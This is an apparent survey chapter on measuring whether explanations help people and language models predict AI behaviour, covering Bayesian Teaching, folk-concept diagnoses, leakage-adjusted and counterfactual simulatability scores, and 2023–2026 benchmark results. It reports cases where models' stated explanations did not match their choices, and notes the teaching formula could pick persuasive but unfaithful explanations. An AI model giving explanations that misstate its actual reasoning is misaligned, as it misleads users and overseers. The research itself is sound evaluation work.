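Across individual photographs, the correlation between the theory's predictions and people's success was 0.86. That figure flatters the theory, because the prior comes from real people's answers and already separates most of the easy photographs from the hard ones. A better test is whether the theory beats simpler or less psychologically plausible versions of itself. Yang and colleagues compared it with three:

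- The first used the prior alone and ignored the map.
- The second compared maps by adding up the differences between their pixels.
- The third replaced the exponential with a symmetrical curve, on which the likelihood doesn't fall steadily as the maps become less alike.

They fitted λ to 88 photographs, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. The full theory had a significantly smaller average squared error than each rival, by 0.014, 0.005 and 0.015 respectively. People evidently use the map, and its resemblance to their own map matters. The evidence that the curve is exponential is weaker, because the researchers didn't test other steadily falling curves, such as a straight line.

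The drawings are also flawed, because the two sets measure slightly different things. For the true label, people were asked to outline the object, but for the other label they were asked which regions they believed "the robot" had attended to.

The drawings also required many participants. The researchers excluded 103 of the 240 people who drew, and would have excluded more had they not relaxed their preregistered rule, though the results were much the same under either rule. Predicting the guesses of 46 people took the answers of 41 and the drawings of 137, so a developer with one set of maps would do better to test them on people directly. The theory saves effort when a developer has many kinds of map to compare on the same photographs, because the prior and the drawings can be reused, but new photographs need new drawings.

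The study also tested only forward simulation, so it doesn't show whether a map for one barn helps anyone predict the label of another.

### Choosing explanations for a modelled learner

A model of the explainee can also be used to select explanations. In Bayesian Teaching, a teacher chooses the explanation most likely to lead a learner to a particular belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula, which in plainer notation is

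teacher(*e* | θ) = learner(θ | *e*) × P(*e*) / Σ learner(θ | *e*′) × P(*e*′)

The target belief is θ, for instance that the network will answer "flagpole". The term learner(θ | *e*) is the probability that the modelled learner believes θ after seeing explanation *e*. P(*e*) represents any prior preference among explanations, such as for short ones, and the sum runs over the pool of possible explanations. Suppose the pool contains three maps with equal P(*e*) that would lead the learner to believe θ with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The teacher then chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A developer could always choose the first map, but Yang and colleagues warn that this can produce consistently poor explanations if the learner model is inaccurate.

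They also argue that every explanation method relies on an assumption about how a learner will interpret the explanation, whether or not its designers state it. SHAP, for example, implies a learner who adds up the features' weights. Writing the assumption down lets researchers test it on real users.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They asked people to guess how a version of ResNet-50 had labelled 150 photographs, 50 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. One kind of explanation was a set of four training images, two from each of the two possible categories. The researchers sampled about a million such sets for a photograph and calculated how likely each was to lead a modelled learner to the network's label. They called a set helpful if this probability was above 0.8. The other kind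 was a saliency map, which they made by covering the photograph with 1,000 random masks in turn and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network more confident of the label.

The analysis covered 631 people in 15 conditions. Someone who knew every true label and expected the network to know it too would have predicted all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. The 76 people who saw no explanation also predicted correct answers more often than mistakes, at 85% and 33%. The 66 who saw helpful examples and maps, with the categories named, predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the mistakes.

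Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, but only because the network was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs. If the same rates held for a network that was right more than about 64% of the time, the explanations would lower overall accuracy. They might still be useful to an auditor looking for mistakes.

Maps helped people predict the network's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Compared with randomly chosen examples, helpful examples improved predictions of correct answers but made no clear difference to predictions of mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that examples help people who don't know the categories well, such as those who can't tell one breed of terrier from another. A map is more useful to people who know what a barn looks like and can see that the network was responding to something else.

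The learner in this experiment was a modified ResNet-50, not a model of human psychology. The probability that a set of examples would lead this learner to the network's label helped predict how well people did when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. This is a serious weakness because belief projection misleads people when the network is wrong. The 2022 theory replaced the artificial learner with an explicit account of how people project their beliefs and compare maps.

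### What the method leaves unchanged

Bayesian Teaching improves the explanation but doesn't change the network. A well-chosen map may help a reader predict that the network will mislabel the barn as a flagpole, but it won't correct the error. The formula also always recommends an explanation, even if every one in the pool would probably fail, because the teacher's probabilities add up to 1. A developer therefore needs a minimum standard for explanations as well as a ranking. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) instead examines which characteristics of an algorithm let people form and use a mental model of it with little effort.

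The formula does not require the target belief to be true. If a lender set θ to "the decision was fair", the same calculation would find the explanation most likely to convince an applicant of this, even if the decision was unfair. The 2021 experiment shows how easily the method could be misused this way, since the same calculation identified both helpful and misleading examples. In a second study, people substantially preferred helpful examples to misleading ones, which offers some protection, but they saw both kinds, and an applicant would see only what the lender had chosen. A requirement meant to serve accuracy must set θ to what the model actually does, as both experiments did, and allow only faithful explanations into the pool.

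### The gaps that readers fill for themselves

Yang and colleagues' 2022 formula compares where the AI and the reader would look, but has no term for what the network detected there. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues focus on this kind of gap in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022). They start from research on the everyday concepts people use to explain one another's behaviour, and assume people apply the same concepts to AI.

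In the main example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when an unseen bump threw it off the road. Someone who follows this explanation has four kinds of information. The internal representation is the software's reading of the limit as 50 km/h. The sign, the camera and the debris are representation causes, because changing them could have changed that reading. The bump is an external cause, because it affected the outcome but not the reading. The contrast case is that with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

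Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the person receiving it a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations don't contradict. Nobody can check every possible observation, so a judgment of coherence depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for contradictions. They treat simulatability, or how well people can predict the machine learning model's behavior, as a special case in which the only contradictions that count are those with the model's final decisions. A wrong prediction shows that the person's mental model contains an error, but doesn't necessarily identify it.

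When an explanation omits one of these kinds of information, readers may supply it themselves and get it wrong. The table lists some of the failures that Jacovi and colleagues identify.

| Method | What it leaves out | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training images | what the network found alike in them | A tiger accompanies the verdict that a cat is a carnivore. The reader thinks stripes matter, but they may not. |
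| Highlighted words | what the model took the word to mean, and what change would matter | "Mexican" is highlighted in a restaurant review. The reader can't tell whether the model cares about the country or the type of food. |
| Concepts found inside the network | what in the image produced the concept | The network detects "whiskers" in a picture of a cat. It may have mistaken blades of grass for them. |
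| Self-explanations | what in the input produced the stated reason | "Because it has whiskers" leaves the same gap, and ordinary language may make the model seem more human than it is. |

The whiskers example also shows that the 2022 theory can correctly predict how a reader will interpret an explanation even when that interpretation is wrong. Suppose a saliency map highlights a cat's face, where a few blades of grass cross the whiskers. A reader who would have highlighted the same place will become more confident that the network recognised a cat, as the theory would predict, but the network may have responded to the grass.

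Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations supply all the relevant kinds of information, and that readers be able to test their guesses by questioning the system. The second recommendation is easier to reconcile with people's preference for explanations that cite only a few causes. Their diagnoses are thought experiments about an imagined reader, so they identify possible misunderstandings but not how often they occur. They also do not give developers a formula for scoring an explanation.

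### Extensions to tables of data

Yang and colleagues suggested extending their theory from images to text and tables. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, model how people use explanations of decisions based on tables, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. They don't need anyone to draw a map. Instead, their modelled reader remembers earlier cases and expects the AI to treat similar ones alike. Each remembered case has an influence of

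exp(−α × distance) / √time

Distance is how much the case differs from the new one, α is the reader's sensitivity to such differences, and time is how long ago the reader saw the case. The exponential again gives less similar cases less influence, and a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much.

The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, and turned their strategies into variants of the model. They then collected predictions from 335 people online. Some saw signed bars showing how strongly each attribute counted for or against a label, and everyone in this group who wasn't guessing seemed to add the bars up. Others saw how important each attribute was but not its direction, and their strategies varied. Between 37% and 39% of them worked out the directions from memory and added up the results, while 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the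 explanation. A method that discards negative weights to make its explanations look simpler may therefore leave readers unsure how to interpret them.

CoAX fitted people's answers more closely than three standard machine learning models did, but it has more adjustable parameters. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, two of the standard models did better than CoAX for the signed bars, and CoAX's advantage was small for the other formats.

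In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) present a companion model for a harder task. They asked 340 people both to predict an AI's decisions and to change one attribute so that the decision would be different. In the model, a reader chooses among strategies by weighing each one's chance of being right against the time it takes. Lists of weights helped people most with wine quality, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with judging whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were less linear. People did worse at changing decisions than at predicting them, and the model mostly reproduced these results.

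Other researchers are trying language models in place of human participants, as in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026). Bin Rawshan and colleagues intend CoAX only for forming and trying out hypotheses, and say firm conclusions still need studies with real users. They also warn that CoAX covers only forward simulation, so developers who optimise explanations for that task alone could neglect others, such as counterfactual prediction.

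## Building a test that isolates what the explanation adds

A test of counterfactual prediction has five steps, and a mistake at any of them can distort the result:

1. Ask the model some questions, and collect its answers and explanations.
2. Produce new inputs that are related to each question.
3. Have a simulator, which can be a person or another language model, predict the model's answers to the new inputs, without the explanation and then with it.
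4. Give the new inputs to the model.
5. Count how many predictions were right under each condition.

In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model judges whether patients have heart disease and gives opposite answers for two patients who differ only in age. A simulator who has read an explanation of the first answer that mentions age has a better chance of predicting the second. To isolate what the explanation adds, the simulator should predict with and without it and have the same information otherwise, because any other difference could account for the improvement. Chen and colleagues had simulators predict only with the explanation, so their precision scores can't measure how much it added.

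### Collecting answers and explanations

Researchers first have to decide which text counts as the explanation. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that Alibaba's open Qwen 3 models gave in their replies with the models' chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, yet the chains of thought helped simulators less. The useful part may have been harder to find in the longer text, so a chain of thought can score low because the simulator reads it poorly.

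The wording of the request seems to matter less. The researchers addressed one model as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and varied its role in a similar way for two other tasks. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves, stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%.

A model may also recognise the test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote in four explanations that the diabetes questions resembled a well-known public dataset. Mayne and colleagues found only six clear cases of such recognition in more than 145,000 explanations, though a model could recognise a dataset without mentioning it.

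### When the explanation gives the answer away

Hase and colleagues designed their leakage adjustment for tests on the same input the explanation describes. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model's explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone could pick the model's answer from that sentence without knowing the question.

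To adjust for this, the simulator makes three predictions: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, the researchers calculate how much accuracy rises when the simulator sees the explanation as well as the question. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the plain average of the two gains:

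LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other 10 lower it from 50% to 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 94%, an apparent gain of 26 percentage points. The adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2, or 10 points, because it weights the two groups equally regardless of size.

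The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.1% of the time with human explanations. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the human explanations scored 14.7. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since they estimate that about 85% of the human explanations leaked too. But they found that leaking was the best predictor of how highly people rated an explanation, so explanations that leak would tend to score higher on a test that relies on ratings.

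The adjusted score can be imprecise, because half of it may depend on a small number of explanations. On another task, one system scored 4.3 with a margin of error of 4.1. A simulator can also correctly guess the model's output from an explanation that doesn't reveal it, which puts the explanation in the wrong group. When Hase and colleagues graded leakage more finely, using the simulator's confidence, the scores typically changed by less than a point.

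Asking about new inputs avoids most of this problem, but leakage can return if the explanation also answers the new question. After reading "most birds can fly, but penguins can't", a simulator can predict the model's answer about penguins by copying the explanation. The explanation is useful for that question, but the correct prediction doesn't show that it helps with any other bird. Researchers could report results on such questions separately.

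### Choosing the new inputs

The quickest way to get new questions is to have a language model write them. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the explanation and asked for questions that the explanation would probably help someone answer. They compared these questions with ones from Polyjuice, a program that edits the original question without using the explanation. Simulators could make a prediction for 53% to 59% of the questions from each source, but the language models' questions were much more varied. On the diversity measure that compares shared words, GPT-4's questions scored 58.9 and Polyjuice's 33.6.

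Questions written from an explanation can miss factors that the explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of someone's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed the prediction when those details changed. Someone writing questions only from that explanation would have had little reason to vary either detail.

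Such questions can also end up testing knowledge of the world. In the hummingbird, pea and dollar bill example, the simulator needs the model's estimate of what a bill weighs as well as the rule in the explanation. Stating the bill's weight in the question would avoid this.

Edits to single words or details keep the new input close to the original, but according to Mayne and colleagues, programs that insert random words often add something irrelevant or make the text incoherent. Changing one detail at a time can't reveal how details interact. It can also produce people who couldn't exist, and a model's answers about them are poor evidence of how it treats real people. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to their own data, it produced an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after the age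 of 40.

Mayne and colleagues therefore used neighbouring records from existing datasets. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, then looked for pairs of records that differed in at most two features. They also required each group of neighbours to include records with different correct answers. The choice of records doesn't depend on what the explanation mentions, and the records contain only combinations that occur in the data.

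Some of the existing records aren't real, however. The employee records in one of the seven datasets are synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas in another. The method also needs data in a table. For other kinds of text, the researchers went back to having a language model edit the cases, with an instruction to keep them possible. Scores also depend on how much the records differ. When the researchers allowed differences in up to three features and then up to five, the NSG fell each time, so two scores are comparable only if the tests allowed similar differences.

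### Seven sets of questions for the same explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth kept the explanations fixed and changed the questions. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that require some unstated fact to answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 (an open model from Meta) each explained their answers both with a chain of thought and with a post-hoc explanation.

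The same three models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions. The other four sets came from edits based on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs. The table includes results from a study in which 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 items, each with one question from every set.

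| Follow-up questions | Example | Models repeated their first answer | People right without explanation | People right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan *if sea level were 4,000 metres higher*? | 47% | 36% | 40% |
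| Added context | Is this animal a good pet, *given that it is a large wild tiger*? | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (instead of a car)? | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | Do *some* birds fly (instead of all)? | 60% | 82% | 84% |

Two language models also acted as judges and made predictions for the whole dataset. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 on average for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations helped about equally.

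The stronger judge gained less from the explanations because it was already more accurate without them. When GPT-4 had written both the chain of thought and the follow-up questions, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807 and the stronger judge's rose from 0.660 to 0.809. Someone who compared only the gains would conclude that the explanations were twice as good for the weaker judge, even though both judges ended at almost the same accuracy.

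The questions that showed the largest gains also differed between the judges. For the weaker judge, they were usually the ones with replaced words. For the stronger judge, questions with changed quantities were among those with the largest gains, while questions with added context left little room for improvement because the judge could already use the extra facts. Hong and Roth treat a larger gain as a sign that a set of questions is more informative. That is risky because choosing questions by their gain also inflates the explanations' score. It would be better to choose questions that separate good explanations from bad ones.

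Much of the judges' gain also came from guessing more often when they had the explanation. They could answer that they couldn't tell, which the overall accuracy counted as wrong. In the example above, the stronger judge guessed on 77% of the questions without the explanation and 92% with it, but the share of its guesses that were right rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it couldn't tell, its accuracy would have risen from about 0.78 to 0.85, half the original gain. The same correction roughly halves the weaker judge's gain.

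Participants had to choose "yes" or "no", and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. In a study of this size, that difference could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Part of that rise may not come from the explanations, because participants always made their predictions without them first and then saw the same questions again. Testing separate groups with and without explanations would have avoided this.

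The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped most when it stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. It helped less when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction.

### Anchoring on the first answer

A simulator can do quite well by always expecting the model to repeat its first answer. Hong and Roth call this anchoring. In their study, volunteers were most accurate on the three sets of questions where the models repeated themselves most often, and least accurate on the set with the fewest repeats. The comparison is rough because the repetition rates come from a larger set of questions than the volunteers saw, but it suggests many of them relied on anchoring. Several also gave it as their reason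 when the new question was close to the old one.

Hong and Roth measured anchoring in the judges as the share of predictions that matched the model's first answer. GPT-4's explanations reduced this share for almost every set of questions. The reduction was often larger when GPT-4's first answer had been wrong, reaching 0.30 in one case. But when Llama 3.3's first answer was wrong, its post-hoc explanations made the stronger judge slightly more likely to predict that answer again on five of the seven sets. A lower share isn't always better, because the model often does repeat its first answer. A fairer measure would compare how often the judges predict a repeat with how often the model gives one.

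Mayne and colleagues found the opposite bias with neighbouring records. Their simulator was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When the original model's answer had stayed the same, the simulator wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. When two records differ in only one or two details, a simulator may treat those details as important.

An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by making the simulator predict fewer or more changes, regardless of its reasons. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation cited mainly her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education.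 In the new record, she had more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five simulators predicted both models' new answers correctly when given the model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

Such clear cases were not typical. For the GPT-5 family, NSG averaged 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Any competent explanation of the same answer would have produced most of the gain, and only the 4.2-point difference reflects something specific to the model that gave the answer.

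### When a language model can replace people

Hase and colleagues needed 1,800 human responses to check 600 examples. Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the people, using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is complete. Two people who each say "yes" half the time and agree on 75% of the questions have a kappa of 0.5.

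| Task | Between people | People and GPT-3.5 | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Which of two replies people prefer | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for them on that task. Chen and colleagues nevertheless kept human simulators there and used GPT-4 for the other task, where they thought its judgements were less noisy than people's. That may be true, but people agreed so little on the second task that matching their level of agreement is easy.

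Good agreement in one test doesn't carry over to another. In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker judge gave the same answer as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, and the stronger judge about 57%. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would have matched the volunteers 50% of the time.

An explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. Hase and colleagues took the simulator's role themselves for 159 explanations that had corrected a wrong prediction by their language model. Only 50 of these also corrected a wrong prediction by the human simulators. The language model had trained on examples of the explained systems' outputs and the people had not, so it could have learned to use signals that would mean nothing to a newcomer. A simulator that stands in for a new user should not be trained on such examples.

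Researchers should also check that the test scores bad explanations lower. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision was 83.4% for the normal explanations and 38.2% for the forced ones. The test can evidently detect a very bad explanation, but it may not be able to separate two fairly good ones. An explanation of a wrong answer also reveals that answer, so some of the gap may come from the answer rather than the reasons for it.

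Using several simulators reduces the risk that one model's quirks decide the result. Mayne and colleagues' five simulators ranked the explained models in a similar order, and leaving out any one of them barely changed the ranking. The size of the gain varied more. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Dividing by the largest possible gain didn't remove the effect of the simulator's strength, so scores are comparable only between models tested with the same simulators. One simulator, Google's Gemma 3 27B, also seemed to favour explanations from models in its own family.

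### Running the model more than once

Randomness in a model's answers limits the score that its explanations can reach. To estimate the limit, Mayne and colleagues put the new questions to two models many times. If *A* is the accuracy of an ideal simulator who always predicts the most common answer, and *B* is the real simulators' accuracy without an explanation, the highest attainable score is

maximum NSG = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

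For Qwen3-32B, *B* was 0.71 and the maximum score was 77.8%, which implies that even an ideal simulator would be right only about 94% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the maximum was 91.0%. The two models' actual scores were almost the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's was 46% of its maximum and Gemma's was 38%. For both models, randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

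A single run can also penalise an honest explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that both outcomes were equivalent and its choice was arbitrary. If this is true, its answers should vary across repeated runs, but a test with one answer per question can't check that. A better test would ask simulators how likely each answer is and compare their estimates with the results of many runs.

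### Questions to ask about someone else's test

- Did simulators make predictions both with and without the explanation, and was everything else the same?
- Who chose the new inputs, and could they expose a factor that the explanation left out?
- Would a correct prediction require facts that neither the question nor the explanation supplies?
- How well would a simulator do by always expecting the model to repeat its first answer?
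- Could simulators decline to guess, and did the score count this as an error?
- If the simulators were language models, how closely did they agree with people on the same task?
- Did the researchers try explanations that ought to fail, such as defences of rejected answers or explanations borrowed from another model?
- How often does the model change its own answer when someone repeats the question?

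## How current language models do on the tests

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published what they described as the first counterfactual simulatability scores for explanations in ordinary language. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering StrategyQA's yes/no questions, with people as simulators, and on choosing which of two replies to a post people would prefer, with GPT-4 as the simulator. The table gives simulation precision, the share of predictable new inputs on which the simulator guessed the model's answer correctly.

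| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Which reply people prefer | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks, by 5.5 and 6.5 points on average. Chains of thought had no clear advantage over post-hoc explanations, averaging about a point lower on the yes/no questions and about a point higher on the preferences.

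Precision wasn't higher on the easier task. The models answered 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, with an average precision of 80%, but got only 67% of the preferences right, with an average precision of 89%. Chen and colleagues suspect that precision depends more on how complicated the model's decision process is. Another possibility is that GPT-4 predicted preferences well because its own preferences resembled those of the models it was simulating, one of which was GPT-4 itself. Precision was also almost unrelated to generality, so explanations that covered a wider range of questions were no more reliable.

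Chen and colleagues considered a precision of about 80% low for questions with two possible answers. Random guessing would score 50%, but they didn't test how well simulators would do without the explanations. If the models also answered 76% of the new yes/no questions correctly, anyone who knew the correct answers could have predicted 76% of the models' answers without any explanation.

### Eighteen models in January 2026

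Mayne and colleagues measured accuracy with and without explanations. They tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, income, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The model always chose between two answers. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the five simulators. The last column shows how often all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

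| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
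| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain (NSG) ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors.

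The 2023 finding that explanations are imprecise is compatible with the 2026 finding that they help, because the first is about accuracy with an explanation and the second is about the gain over having none. Simulators correctly predicted 82% of GPT-5.2's answers with an explanation, compared with less than 75% without one. The 82% is about the same as the precision of GPT-4's explanations on yes/no questions.

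GPT-4's explanations might have helped just as much. If readers would have been right 75% of the time without them, a precision of 83.9% would mean an NSG of 36%. If readers would have been right 84% of the time anyway, the explanations added nothing. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of results whether explanations improved between 2023 and 2026. The results are also hard to compare because the inputs were different and Chen and colleagues left out questions on which the reader couldn't make a prediction.

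A model doesn't have to be good at a task for its explanations to help. Gemma 3 27B averaged only 49.5% accuracy on the six datasets that have correct answers, yet it had one of the highest NSGs. The models' stated confidence in their answers was some guide to whether an explanation would help, but not to whether the answer was right. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. But only 57% of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the low-confidence ones.

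### Size, reasoning and training

Among the Qwen 3 models, NSG rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 35.6% at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5% to 36.5% between the two smallest models and then levelled off. Among the proprietary models, NSG had no consistent relationship with size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, above both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, and Gemini 3 Flash scored above Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne and colleagues suggest that greater size raises NSG only until models reach a modest level of ability.

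*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger effect of model size on a different test, in which a model explains its decision by proposing an edit to the input that would change the decision, and researchers check whether the edit works. Larger models succeeded more often. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model could describe its criteria well enough to help a simulator and still misjudge exactly which edit would change its answer. Asking models to base the edit on a stated rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but less likely to work.

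Mayne and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer before answering helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all. They also tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, saved at successive stages of training. NSG was flat or fell while the models were learning from large amounts of general text. It mostly rose during the later training that turned them into assistants, and reached 34.3% in the final version of the larger reasoning model. This pattern may not hold for other model families.

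### When every simulator is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The count includes cases in which the simulators would have been wrong even without the explanation, and others that may be due to chance. Qwen3-32B gives something other than its most common answer about 6% of the time, and correct predictions of its usual answer are then counted as wrong. That could account for much of its 7.4% rate of highly misleading explanations.

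In the dilemma where GPT-5.2 claimed to follow a principle of not intervening but swerved when the sexes were swapped, Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In the original version, four men were in a car heading for a barrier, and four women were crossing the road on a red signal. Each group contained two doctors and an executive. Claude wrote that the two groups were equivalent and that the car should not actively harm people, even if they were breaking the law. When the women were in the car and the men were crossing, it chose to swerve into the men.

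Explanations were least helpful for these moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, and most helpful for the diabetes records, with 42.8%. For all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, explanations of moral choices made predictions significantly worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so for every 100 errors that simulators made without its explanations, they made about 130 with them. Its NSG over all seven datasets was 33.7%, so the overall score doesn't show that its explanations made predictions worse on the dilemmas.

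A further test used questions about social stereotypes. In one, the model must decide whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, given that the professor made mistakes in some paperwork. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their overall scores. Perhaps models explain themselves less well when a question concerns morality or prejudice. But the researchers built the related inputs for these two sets differently from those for the medical and business records, so the subject may not be the only reason for the low scores.

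There was little sign that the models' explanations generally hid prejudice. When predicting income, highly misleading explanations were more common if the new person differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. For breast cancer, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. The result for race is only mildly reassuring. In the income data, the details that most often changed the models' answers also tended to be the ones they explained badly, so race may have looked harmless because it seldom changed an answer.

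### Whether a model knows something about itself

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer, partly to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own answers. They took replacement explanations only from other model families, used the three best models from each family, and excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation.

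| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were significantly better than borrowed ones in every family, but borrowed ones still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. The advantage of a model's own explanations, calculated from unrounded scores, was largest for breast cancer, at 4.6 points, and smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 0.9.

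The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. One ordinary source of this knowledge could be the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which other models don't see. It can't be the only source, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

But the experiment is only weak evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Each outside model was explaining its own answer, not the tested model's matching one, and hadn't seen how the tested model answered any further questions. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of the tested model's further answers might have written an equally useful explanation.

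A model could also gain this advantage without examining itself. Suppose it has learned that recent hires are likely to leave. It will tend to mention a short time at the company when it explains such a prediction, and to change the prediction for someone who has been there longer. The explanation matches the behaviour because both come from the same learned association. A stricter test would let an outside model study many of the first model's answers before writing the explanation.

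### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

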